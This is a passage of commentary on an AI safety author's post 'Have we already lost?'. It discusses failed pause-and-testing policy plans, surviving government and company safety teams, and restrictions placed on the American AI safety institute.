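Some people in the network have judged their own record harshly. *Have we already lost?* begins with the plan that its author remembers from 2024. Companies would promise to pause if tests revealed serious dangers, and researchers would use the extra time to solve the remaining problems with AI's help. The tests were also supposed to build political will. Two years later, the author thought that many of the policy plans had failed and that their own expectations had been naive. One reader objected that this had been the plan of only one part of the field.

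The author still answered no to the question in the title. One reason was that government institutes and company safety teams still existed, and many had grown. Another was that Mythos had given people a concrete danger to think about, and people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. The author also noted that Americans distrusted AI because of electricity use and lost jobs, not extinction.

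These posts appeared before the White House stopped the American institute from publishing and before the June export controls. Counting the institutes that still exist makes the record look better than it is, because the American one could keep its researchers and still be barred from publishing. Britain's AISI is much better evidence for the author's optimism, although Parliament has given it no more legal protection than Congress has given the American institute.
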